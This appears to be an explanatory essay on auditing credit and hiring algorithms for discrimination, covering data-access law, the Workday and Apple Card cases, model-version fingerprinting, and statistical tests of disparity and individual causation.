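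In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary for general readers, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) recommend secure environments in which auditors analyse real records remotely without taking them away. They add that a worrying disparity should be taken seriously even when the data are imperfect, because incomplete data usually hide bias. But in their experiments, when a model treated both groups alike and values were missing mainly for the disadvantaged group, the audit exaggerated the disparity. An auditor who finds a disparity should therefore check whose records are incomplete before reporting it.

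### Access requests, trade secrets and source code

The applicant can get the first item on the auditor's list herself. Under the GDPR, the bank must normally give her a free copy of her personal data within a month of her request. The copy should include the salary the bank recorded and the score it gave her. She won't get other applicants' files or a chance to test the system this way.

People who request their data don't have to say why they want it. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a patient could get a first copy of his dental records free of charge even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist. In March 2026, in a case about the German optician Brillen Rottler, the Court held that a company can refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made it only to manufacture a claim for compensation. That exception doesn't apply to a woman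 who wants to know why a bank refused her.

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would let an organisation refuse a person's request for her data, or charge for it, if she abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. A bank could then argue that seeking evidence of sex discrimination is such a purpose.

The bank may also call the information a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held in 2025 that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy. The same applies if the information includes other people's data. The Court of Justice also found that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

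This helps the applicant because someone independent can look at what the company wants to hide. But the ruling concerns the information needed to explain the decision about her, and does not give her auditor the bank's code or a right to run tests.

For public bodies, Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, ordering the government to disclose the source code of BOSCO, a program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bills. Civio, a transparency organisation, had asked for the code in 2018 after finding that the program was rejecting people who qualified, among them some widowed pensioners. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed with it.

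BOSCO was a good candidate for this because it applies rules that legislators wrote, so a programmer can compare the code with the law line by line. A bank's system may have learned its rules from past loans, in which case an auditor can learn little from the code without the weights. Civio also relied on Spain's transparency law, which gives people access to information held by public bodies, so a refused borrower can't use it to get records from a private bank.

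### Court disclosure in Mobley v. Workday

American courts can order much wider disclosure, but only after someone sues. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a vendor of recruitment software, alleging that its tools screened out applicants who were black, over forty or disabled. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind to target such software broadly. The plaintiffs have since found that a court will make a vendor produce only a little of the evidence.

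On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, denied the plaintiffs the data from Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. They write for corporate lawyers and recommend that companies structure their bias tests the same way. If many do, the best evidence about these systems will become harder to get.

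Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data from them on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the same tools when it hires. These reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they can't replace the records of people who applied to its customers.

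On 22 June another judge, Rita Lin, allowed most of the recent amendments to the lawsuit, including a claim that the software rejects people because of proxies for disability such as gaps in employment. A Workday spokesperson replied that the company tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Beeler had already held that mentioning outside the litigation that the tests existed did not waive privilege, so Workday can cite its tests in public while keeping the data from the people suing it.

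Workday now uses the missing records in its defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company filed an opposition on 10 November to the plaintiffs' request to represent applicants nationwide as a class. In a second filing that day, it asked Judge Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages.

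Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejection or silence at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. That could mean the features make no difference, but most applicants to any large employer are rejected or hear nothing, so their accounts can't show whether they do. An auditor would need the employers' data to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the feature on and with it off.

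Lin will hear both sides' requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminates. A law on audits requested by affected people could avoid the dispute over who controls the data by requiring the vendor and its customers to produce the records jointly. It should also give the auditor the organisation's bias tests, or at least the data needed to repeat them.

### Data that applicants pool themselves

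Hacohen (2023) observes in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* that independent auditors often still depend on information that the audited company controls. He proposes that users lead the audit or give their own data to an outside auditor. His work concerns online platforms, but people who were refused loans can do the same if each person requests their own file and gives a copy to someone they trust.

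In 2018, the OpenSCHUFA project asked people in Germany to request their records from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, and donate them to the project. More than 2,000 people did. Journalists from Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the files and found that some people had poor ratings even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them.

Pooled files are useful for disproving general claims. If a bank tells the auditor that it ignores career breaks, one applicant's file containing a deduction for a career break is enough to prove it wrong. Hacohen suggests a similar check for platforms, comparing their official rules for removing content with users' records of what the platforms removed.

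Donated files are much worse for measuring rates. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the bank refuses 30% of each. Refused women are angrier, so one in five of them donates her file, compared with one in ten of everyone else. The auditor receives 60 files from refused women and 70 from successful ones, so the refusal rate for women appears to be 46%. The rate for men still appears to be 30%, so the difference in who donated accounts for the entire 16-point gap.

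Volunteers' data can still help an auditor check the bank's own figures, particularly if the auditor can match donated files to the bank's records and see whether any are missing or altered. Companies don't always tolerate such projects. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithm under pressure from Meta, Instagram's owner.

### When nobody recorded the protected characteristic

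Demographic data is often missing, as ages were in the Workday data. US lenders must collect information on race, ethnicity and sex for most mortgages, which is why Dai and colleagues could use mortgage data in their simulation. For most other loans, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask for this information. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. The AI Act lets companies process this restricted data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions, but an outside auditor would still need its own legal basis.

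The best solution is for the auditor to write to a random sample of everyone who applied, successful or not, and ask them to volunteer their ethnic origin or any disability. People may answer more freely if the bank never sees their answers. But those who suspect discrimination may be the most likely to reply, which would distort the result, as it does with donated files. The auditor should at least compare the bank's refusal rate for people who replied with its rate for those who didn't.

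Auditors can also link the bank's decisions to records that someone else holds. When auditors examined how the Dutch student finance agency selected students for fraud checks, the national statistics office supplied totals by migration background, so the auditors could compare groups without learning any student's origin. This works well in countries with good population registers, but few registers cover religion or sexual orientation.

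If neither is possible, the auditor can infer the characteristic. First names often reveal sex, and graduation years suggest age. US regulators have estimated the probability that a person belongs to each racial group by combining census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of her neighbourhood. The CFPB and the Justice Department used this method against Ally, a car lender that agreed in 2013 to pay $98 million, including $80 million for minority borrowers. Critics said the method exaggerated the disparities.

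Inference errors can make a gap look smaller or larger. Suppose a bank refuses 40% of women and 30% of men. If 80% of the people the auditor labels as women really are women, and 20% of those she labels as men are women too, she will measure refusal rates of 38% and 32%. The true gap of 10 points has shrunk to 6. When errors are unrelated to the decision, the rule is

measured gap = (p − q) × true gap,

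where p is the share of real women among people labelled women, and q is their share among people labelled men. Here p − q is 0.6. If the auditor can ask a sample of applicants and estimate p and q, she can divide the measured gap by 0.6 and recover the true one.

The correction fails when errors in the racial labels are related to the decision. Suppose 1,000 black people and 1,000 white people apply to a bank. Half the black applicants live in mostly black neighbourhoods, where the bank refuses 40% of them. All the other applicants live elsewhere, where it refuses 20% of each group. The true refusal rates are 30% for black applicants and 20% for white ones. An auditor who labels people by neighbourhood alone will compare 500 "black" applicants at 40% with 1,500 "white" ones at 20%, and report a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 10.

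She could count a person as, say, 0.7 black and 0.3 white instead of assigning them a single race. That gives the right answer only if race makes no further difference to refusals among people with the same surname and neighbourhood, which is close to assuming what she is trying to find out. Zaccour and colleagues cite research showing that proxies such as surname and neighbourhood are unreliable for measuring disparities, and they gave their simulated auditors the real data.

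An auditor who has to infer people's characteristics should try several methods and report how much the gap between groups varies by method. She shouldn't infer disability or sexual orientation, because the guesses would be poor and could harm people if they leaked.

### Proving which version made the decision

An audit needs records of the system that made the decision, but a bank may update its model every few months, and the audit may begin long after the refusal. For every decision, the bank should log the inputs, the model version, the cut-off, the score, the time and any change staff made. From December 2027, the AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. This is far too short, given that the Uber drivers waited six years for a decision. Stewart recommends three years, and would presume in the applicant's favour if the organisation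 hasn't kept the original version.

A bank could still edit its logs or keep a cleaned-up copy of the model. To prevent this, the bank can run each version of the model through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing one weight produces a completely different fingerprint. When the bank starts using a version, it sends the regulator the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about how the model works. It also stores a sealed copy of the model and the software that prepares the inputs. At the audit, the auditor recomputes the fingerprint from the sealed copy and checks that it matches the one the regulator holds.

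That proves the copy is genuine, but the bank might have used another model for the applicant. The bank should also fingerprint her log entry, including her inputs, her score and the model version, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents. If the refusal letter includes this fingerprint, the bank can't quietly rewrite the entry later. The auditor then runs the logged inputs through the sealed copy and should get the same score. This is fairly simple for an ordinary credit model but much harder if the system uses another company's language model, which that company may change or withdraw without telling the bank.

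If a bank won't let an auditor handle its model even under seal, it can use a zero-knowledge proof instead. This cryptographic method lets the bank prove, without revealing the model, that the model with a given fingerprint produces a given score from the applicant's inputs. The auditor can check the proof quickly, but creating it takes far more computing power than running the model, so the method is more practical for a small credit model than for a large language model.

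None of these methods can detect a false salary entered before the bank made the fingerprint, and a perfectly documented model can still discriminate. A company could also build a test system that behaves better than the live one, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its cars to recognise emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual changes to the inputs and penalise companies that treat test queries differently. An auditor with legal permission could also send test applications through the bank's ordinary website and compare the results with those from the sealed copy.

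The bank has to create the fingerprints before it knows who will complain. If it waits until the auditor contacts it, it can fingerprint whichever version looks best.

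## Testing whether a group is treated worse

Once the auditor has a lender's records, she can check whether it treats women worse than men. Suppose the lender used a single version of its system to decide 10,000 loan applications last year. It approved 4,800 of the 8,000 men who applied (60%) and 900 of the 2,000 women (45%). The gap could mean that the lender treats women worse, but it may also have innocent causes, which the auditor has to check one at a time.

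### Choosing the groups and the outcome

The auditor should write down which groups and which outcome she will compare before she sees any results. If she runs separate tests on 20 groups that the lender treats identically, and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in each, she has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The requests that led to the audit are a good basis for choosing the groups. If several came from women over fifty, she should name that group in advance rather than search every combination of age and sex for a difference.

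Comparing only approval rates can miss worse treatment, because a lender could approve men and women equally often but give the women smaller loans. The choice of average also matters. Blascak and Tranfaglia (2025), in *Gender Differences in Credit Card Limits*, estimate that among Americans who applied for a mortgage alone, men's total credit card limits averaged about $1,300 more than women's, but women's median limit was slightly higher. The gap in the mean came mainly from people with very high limits, so an auditor who compared only medians would have missed it.

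### Comparing the rates

The lender approved 60% of men and 45% of women, a difference of 15 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The lender's 75% is below this threshold. But the rule covers employers, so an auditor can apply it to loans only by analogy, and even in employment it doesn't decide a case. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) points out that the EEOC itself called it "merely a rule of thumb" and that machine learning researchers give it far more weight than the law does.

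An impact ratio can also hide a large difference in refusal rates. Suppose another lender approves 98% of men and 96% of women. Its impact ratio is 0.98, which passes easily, but the lender refuses women twice as often as men. An auditor should therefore publish the rates as well as the ratio.

The four-fifths rule may soon disappear from federal guidance. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, and the National Law Review says the withdrawal is projected to take effect in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance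 Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) stresses that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Auditors can still calculate the ratio if the guidelines are withdrawn, as New York City's law requires for hiring tools.

### Checking for chance

Even a lender that ignores sex will rarely approve exactly the same share of men and women. The auditor therefore asks how large a gap luck alone would typically produce. The lender approved 57% of all applicants. If sex made no difference, the typical chance gap (the standard error) would be

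√[0.57 × 0.43 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)] ≈ 0.0124,

or about 1.2 percentage points. The real gap of 15 points is about 12 times as large. Statisticians call this multiple z, and luck pushes it beyond 2 in either direction only about 5% of the time. A z of 12 practically never happens by chance.

If the lender had a hundredth of the applicants and approved 48 of 80 men and 9 of 20 women, the rates and the impact ratio would be the same, but z would be only about 1.2. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five, so the auditor couldn't rule out luck.

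She can't clear the lender either. With so few applicants, the data are consistent with anything from a 9-percentage-point advantage for women to a 39-point disadvantage. If the rates and the mix of men and women stayed the same, the gap would become statistically significant at around 260 applicants.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. His approach also identifies a "no-power zone", where there are too few people to detect a disparity of a given size. Every audit should report the smallest disparity it could have detected, because a finding of no disparity means little if the auditor could have detected only a gap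 of 30 points or more.

Very large samples have the opposite problem. With a million men and a million women, approval rates of 60% and 59.8% would give a z of nearly 3, although a difference that small would matter to very few people. According to Chien and colleagues, courts generally want a disparity to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter, with evidence that the challenged practice caused it.

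### Comparing like with like

The lender now objects that the men who applied had higher incomes. The auditor splits the applicants into two income bands:

| Income band | Men approved | Women approved | Rate for men | Rate for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,750 of 5,000 | 375 of 500 | 75% | 75% |
| Low | 1,050 of 3,000 | 525 of 1,500 | 35% | 35% |
| All applicants | 4,800 of 8,000 | 900 of 2,000 | 60% | 45% |

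The lender approved men and women at the same rate within each income band. The overall gap arose because 62.5% of the men were in the high band but only 25% of the women. To combine the bands into one test, the auditor works out how many women the lender would have approved at each band's overall rate. That is 75% of 500 plus 35% of 1,500, or 900, which is the number it approved. If she had ignored income, she would have expected 57% of 2,000, or 1,140, and concluded that the lender had approved 240 too few women.

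Real data are messier than this, and lenders consider more than income, so auditors often use regression. This statistical method estimates how strongly a person's sex is associated with the result among people with similar incomes, debts and other characteristics.

The result weakens a claim of direct discrimination. If the system took points off for being a woman, women should do worse than men in the same income band, and they don't. The result isn't a complete defence, because two income bands make for a crude comparison. The women in the high band might have better repayment records than the men there, in which case equal approval rates would be suspicious. The lender might also have chosen an income rule because it knew the rule would exclude women.

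The table shows that a neutral income rule puts women at a disadvantage, so the claim of indirect discrimination is still open. When the lender replies that it treats men and women with the same income alike, it assumes that it may use income this way, which is what it has to justify.

An auditor who compares only people whose inputs are identical apart from sex can't detect a proxy for sex, such as part-time work. A system that doesn't use sex will always pass this test, because identical inputs produce identical results. The test can still expose a system that uses sex, or staff who override the system's decisions to women's disadvantage. But if women lose loans because they work part-time, comparing part-timers only with part-timers removes the effect the auditor is looking for. To test for indirect discrimination, she should hold constant only the factors whose use the lender has justified.

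Nearly every lender uses credit scores, but holding them constant in an audit can hide bias in the scores themselves. Chien and colleagues warn of "cascading algorithmic bias", where one system's biased score becomes an input to the next. They describe a lawsuit by rental applicants in Massachusetts against SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. The applicants argued that Black and Hispanic people were more likely to have low credit scores, and that SafeRent's score did not account for the fact that a public housing voucher guarantees the landlord's monthly payment. An auditor who compared only applicants with equal credit scores would have missed part of the harm they alleged. In 2024 SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring, particularly for voucher holders.

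Equal overall rates don't prove equal treatment either. A system could penalise women for one characteristic and reward them for another, so that the totals balance. Ferrara proposes measuring how much each input contributed to each person's score, then training a second model to predict people's sex from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, he concludes that the system treats the groups differently. But this test would probably also flag the invented lender, which applies the same income rule to everyone, because low income reduces more women's scores. A positive result could therefore mean either direct or indirect discrimination in law.

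### Examining the justification

In the EU, the lender has to justify the income rule by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The US standard is "business necessity", and how much that requires is now disputed. *DOJ*, a note by the law firm Manatt, explains that under the Justice Department's June opinion an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Nearly any income rule would pass that test. Under a stricter test, the auditor has to find out whether income predicts repayment at this lender, and whether the system's predictions are as good for women as for men.

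Calibration measures whether a prediction means the same thing for both groups. If the system gives some applicants an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% of the women and about 80% of the men among them should repay. Error rates measure how often the system is wrong about people who would repay and how often it is wrong about people who would default. The most important error rate for a borrower is the share of people who would have repaid that the lender refused.

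Suppose that, for both men and women, 90% of the people this lender approves repay, and 50% of those it refuses would have repaid.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants who would repay | 5,920 of 8,000 (74%) | 1,360 of 2,000 (68%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 4,320 of 4,800 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 1,600 of 3,200 (50%) | 550 of 1,100 (50%) |
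| Good borrowers whom the lender refuses | 1,600 of 5,920 (27%) | 550 of 1,360 (40%) |
| Bad borrowers whom the lender approves | 480 of 2,080 (23%) | 90 of 640 (14%) |

The lender can truthfully say that its decisions are equally reliable for men and women, even though, among applicants who would have repaid, it rejects women one and a half times as often as men.

The two measures conflict because 74% of the men would repay but only 68% of the women would. Suppose the lender tries to equalise the errors by approving more women, until it refuses only 27% of the women who would repay. It can't tell which of the women it refused would repay, so it has to approve about 365 more of them to reach about 182 who would. Only 78% of approved women then repay, compared with 90% of approved men, and the lender approves 43% of the women who will default but only 23% of the men who will.

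A better model would reduce these errors but wouldn't remove the conflict unless it were perfect. For any group, let b be the share of applicants who would repay, v the share of approved applicants who repay, t the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves and f the share of bad borrowers whom it approves. Approved good borrowers then make up t × b of all applicants, and approved bad borrowers f × (1 − b). Since the ratio of bad to good among the approved is (1 − v)/v,

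f = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − v)/v] × t.

Suppose a lender approves the same share of the men and women who would repay, and the same share of approved men and women do repay. If the share of all applicants who would repay differs between men and women, the share of would-be defaulters who get approved must also differ, unless no approved borrower defaults. Chien and colleagues mention results of this kind as an obstacle to finding a fairer model, because an alternative can look better on one measure and worse on another.

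The auditor shouldn't resolve the conflict by choosing whichever measure she prefers, since each bears on a different claim.

| Claim | Measure that fits | Result at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral rule disadvantages women | Approval rates and impact ratio | 60% and 45%; ratio 0.75 |
| The lender treats women worse than similar men | Approval rates within bands, or a regression | No gap |
| The system makes more mistakes at women's expense | Error rates | It refuses 27% of good male borrowers and 40% of good female ones |
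| The justification fails because the predictions are unreliable for women | Calibration | Equally reliable for both |

Error rates matter most when the error itself harms someone. A shopper whom staff wrongly accuse of stealing is harmed even if the system's flags are well calibrated. Chien and colleagues discuss the case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers. One stored image set off more than 900 alerts in five days. The resulting order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

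For loans, however, the auditor usually can't calculate the error rates in the table, because refused applicants have no repayment record with the lender. A lender could collect this data by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It would lose some money on them but learn whether its income rule is too strict.

In the United States, the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the CFPB rule that removed disparate impact from federal credit law. Rouzer (2026) announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The FTC has also stopped enforcing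 disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). California's legislators, by contrast, passed a bill that would let the state step up its own enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if the lender justifies its income rule, it may lose if another rule would serve it as well and harm women less. Suppose the auditor tries a model that considers rent payments as well as income. It approves 60% of men and 54% of women, which raises the impact ratio to 0.9, and 90% of approved borrowers still repay. The lender will then struggle to justify keeping the old model.

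Alternatives like this probably exist for many systems. Chien and colleagues cite research showing that models with the same accuracy can produce very different disparities, a phenomenon called the Rashomon effect. In a 2007 settlement over allegedly discriminatory insurance premiums, Allstate denied the claims but agreed to introduce a new pricing algorithm. Chien and colleagues argue that investigators lack an efficient way to search for alternatives.

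In US employment cases, once the employer has justified a practice as a business necessity, the worker has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative was available. For an ordinary credit model with a few dozen inputs, an auditor who has the data can train some alternatives. That isn't realistic for a large AI model that scores CVs and video interviews, because training a comparable model would cost far more than most applicants could pay, and the developer will probably claim that the data are a trade secret.

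Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to estimate whether a better model exists without building one. If every possible model is plotted by its prediction error and by the gap between two groups' approval rates, the best models form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Along this curve, the gap can't be narrowed without accepting more error. If the employer's model lies well away from the curve, some other model would be at least as accurate and have a smaller gap.

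Normally, a worker could draw this curve only by training many models as large as the employer's. Cen and colleagues derive a formula that avoids this. In simplified form, it is

lowest error for a given gap ≈ B + S(gap).

S gives the curve its shape, which depends on the people whom the model assesses. The size of the model and the amount of training data affect only B, which moves the whole curve up or down. B shrinks in a predictable way as the model and the data grow, often roughly in proportion to 1/√(model size) and 1/√(amount of data). The worker can therefore learn the shape from small models and calculate how far down the curve would move for a large one. She would proceed as follows:

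1. She obtains test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of how large the employer's model is and how much data went into it.
2. She trains small models with different penalties for unequal approval rates, and records each model's error and gap.
3. She fits the formula's seven constants to the best of these results.
4. She enters the size of the employer's model and of its training data, and checks how far the model lies from the resulting curve.

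If the employer's model lies far from the curve, the employer could probably have found a fairer one without much extra effort. The employer never has to hand over the model, so the request is harder to refuse on grounds of secrecy.

Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough to fit the formula's seven constants. Their own experiment used many more, with three runs at each of 100 penalty settings, on 10,000 artificial people described by 20 numbers. The formula matched the results well for models of different sizes, even though the data broke one of its assumptions, that a person's other characteristics are unrelated to their group. They did not vary the amount of training data or test the method on real applicants.

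Cen and colleagues also argue that the method errs in the employer's favour, because a worker's small models will never quite reach the true frontier. That is true of the models she trains, but her estimate for a much larger model could be wrong in either direction. They found that several sets of constants fitted the same results, and suggest that one might pick a curve lying entirely below the observed points. That would make the employer's model look worse, so I expect the employer's expert to attack this choice first.

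Cen and colleagues say they don't know whether courts would accept an estimated alternative as proof. They suggest that it could at least support a request for data that a judge had denied, which seems the more realistic use. A better solution, which they attribute to other legal scholars, would be to require companies to search for alternatives before deploying a system. Companies already have the data, and an auditor could then check how thoroughly they had searched.

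### What investigators need from researchers

Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and the web for US legal actions over algorithmic discrimination, and analysed 15, including lawsuits, regulators' investigations and complaints to regulators. They identify three areas where academic research doesn't give investigators what they need, in addition to the search for alternatives and the problem of biased scores feeding other systems.

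Researchers have plenty of fairness measures, but few tested methods that would hold up in court and could be used to calculate damages. Some systems need new measures. An impact ratio based on approvals can't be used for housing adverts, for example, because people don't apply to see them. In a 2022 settlement over such adverts, Meta agreed to reduce the difference between the mix of people eligible to see an advert and the mix who saw it.

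Academic tests also tend to assume complete data, whereas investigators often get partial and inconsistent records. Public data can help a great deal. For example, mortgage applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union over alleged racial discrimination could cite a federal study of the data that US mortgage lenders have to report. In the Allstate case, however, the company kept no record of its customers' race, so nobody could identify everyone who should be notified about the settlement. Inferring race from names and addresses helps, but investigators need better ways to account for the resulting uncertainty in their final figures.

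Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the 15 cases are not a complete list, so the cases can't show how common each problem is. Many of them also ended in settlements, which show what a company was willing to pay or change but not which statistics a judge would have accepted.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In the best-known investigation of this kind, individual complaints led to a regression analysis. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and Goldman decided who got a card and how much they could borrow. On 7 November, a tech entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share property. Apple's customer service couldn't explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

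Goldman reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before challenging their limit. These changes were a full remedy for the two women, but nobody had yet established whether the system discriminated.

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises Goldman's bank, opened an investigation within days of the first tweets. A journalist at Fortune (2019) asked her husband to apply, and he got a limit of $7,500, while hers was $20,000, although their credit scores were virtually identical. Neither her case nor the entrepreneur's is enough to show how Goldman treated women in general.

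According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), officials read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch until the first complaints. The department's statisticians used regression to look for disparate impact, which "did not bear out violations of fair lending laws". Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Officials also found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that the bank judged women by a different standard.

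The department also asked Goldman to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. Each time, the bank could cite lawful factors such as income, debts, missed payments or credit score. The bank assessed spouses separately, although many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal limits. Spouses' credit records often differed. One spouse might be named on the mortgage and the other not, or one might have several credit cards and the other only one.

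On 23 March 2021 (Goodwin, *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA*, 2021), the department announced that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, direct or indirect, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

The finding is fairly convincing on direct discrimination, because a sound regression on nearly 400,000 applicants should have detected even a small penalty for women. It is less convincing on indirect discrimination, because it compares only women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics". If wives have thinner credit records because banks put the mortgage in the husband's name, a rule that rewards long records will give women lower limits, and comparing people with equal records won't reveal it. The department recognised in its report that lenders may lawfully consider income and credit history, but that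 these factors often reflect past discrimination.

Outsiders can't settle the question from the report. It doesn't give the average limits of men and women, the size of any gap that remained after the regression, or the factors the statisticians held constant. It also doesn't explain how they knew each applicant's sex or describe a search for a less discriminatory model. The department could have published most of this without revealing anyone's personal data or Goldman's formula.

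Research on the wider card market suggests that the missing figures matter. Blascak and Tranfaglia found a gap between men's and women's total limits, and differences in income and credit records don't account for most of it. They attribute 87% of the gap to differences in how the same observed characteristics relate to men's and women's limits. This doesn't contradict New York's finding, because their data cover all of a person's cards, and men may apply for more cards or ask for increases more often. But a gap between men and women may remain even when an auditor compares people with similar finances.

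The inquiry also led to practical changes. Federal law required Goldman to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so many complainants had never learned why their limits were low. Apple's website now describes the data used in these decisions. In June 2020 the companies started a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debt. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them for a card.

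Almost everyone who complained to the department did so because their earlier credit applications had gone well and this result surprised them. A woman used to being refused credit would have had less reason to be surprised and may never have complained.

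## Testing whether one person's decision was discriminatory

A woman who was refused a loan may ask whether the decision on her own application was discriminatory, but an audit of the lender shows how it treated women in general. The group figures are some evidence about her case, but less than most people would expect.

### From the group's gap to one refusal

The lender refused 55% of women and 40% of men. Suppose for the moment that discrimination explains the whole gap. The lender refused 1,100 of its 2,000 female applicants. At the men's rate it would have refused 800, so discrimination accounts for 300 of the 1,100. If an auditor knows nothing else about a refused woman, the chance that she is one of the 300 is

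(0.55 − 0.40) / 0.55 ≈ 27%.

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that her version of events is more likely than not (a probability above 50%). Each of the 1,100 women would lose if she sued individually with only this evidence, even though the lender had discriminated against 300 of them.

The formula gives more than 50% only if the lender refuses women more than twice as often as men. If it refuses 40% of men, it would have to refuse more than 80% of women. (Some US courts use the same arithmetic in toxic exposure cases, asking whether a chemical more than doubled the rate of a disease.) The impact ratio is a poor guide here. The lender with a ratio of 0.98 refused 4% of women and 2% of men, so half of its refusals of women would be due to the gap.

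The 27% depends on there being no confounding, meaning that without discrimination the lender would have refused women at the same rate as men. That isn't true of this lender, because its female applicants had lower incomes and it approved men and women equally often within each income band. Once the auditor accounts for income, the group figures are no evidence that the lender penalised a refused woman for her sex as such.

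The 27% also assumes that the system never favours a woman because she is a woman. If it sometimes does, the true figure is higher, so without confounding 27% is a minimum. Suppose the system refused 500 women whom it would have approved as men, but approved 200 others whom it would have refused as men. The net effect is still 300 extra refusals, but the chance that discrimination caused any given one of the 1,100 refusals rises to 45%. At the extreme, all 1,100 could be discriminatory if the system also approved 800 women whom it would have refused as men. That is far-fetched, but we can't rule it out from the rates alone.

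For a claim of indirect discrimination, the auditor has to ask whether the lender refused this woman because of the income rule. The lender refuses 65% of low-income women and 25% of high-income ones, so the same formula gives (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.65, or about 62%, as the share of refusals in the low band that are due to income. The true share is probably lower, because people with low incomes also tend to have smaller savings and more missed payments. A refused woman in the high band cannot use this argument, since the rule worked in her favour.

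The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 2017, in a case about a Home Office promotion exam. Older and ethnic minority staff passed less often, and nobody knew why. The Court held that candidates who failed didn't have to explain their group's lower pass rate, but that the Home Office could defeat an individual's claim by showing that he had failed for a reason of his own, such as not preparing. The auditor therefore has to check the refused borrower's file for a reason of this kind.

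### Rerunning the application

The auditor starts by running the logged inputs through the version of the system that made the decision. If the score doesn't match the one in the log, the log is incomplete, the version is wrong or a member of staff changed something. If it matches, she goes through the inputs with the applicant, corrects any mistakes and runs the application again.

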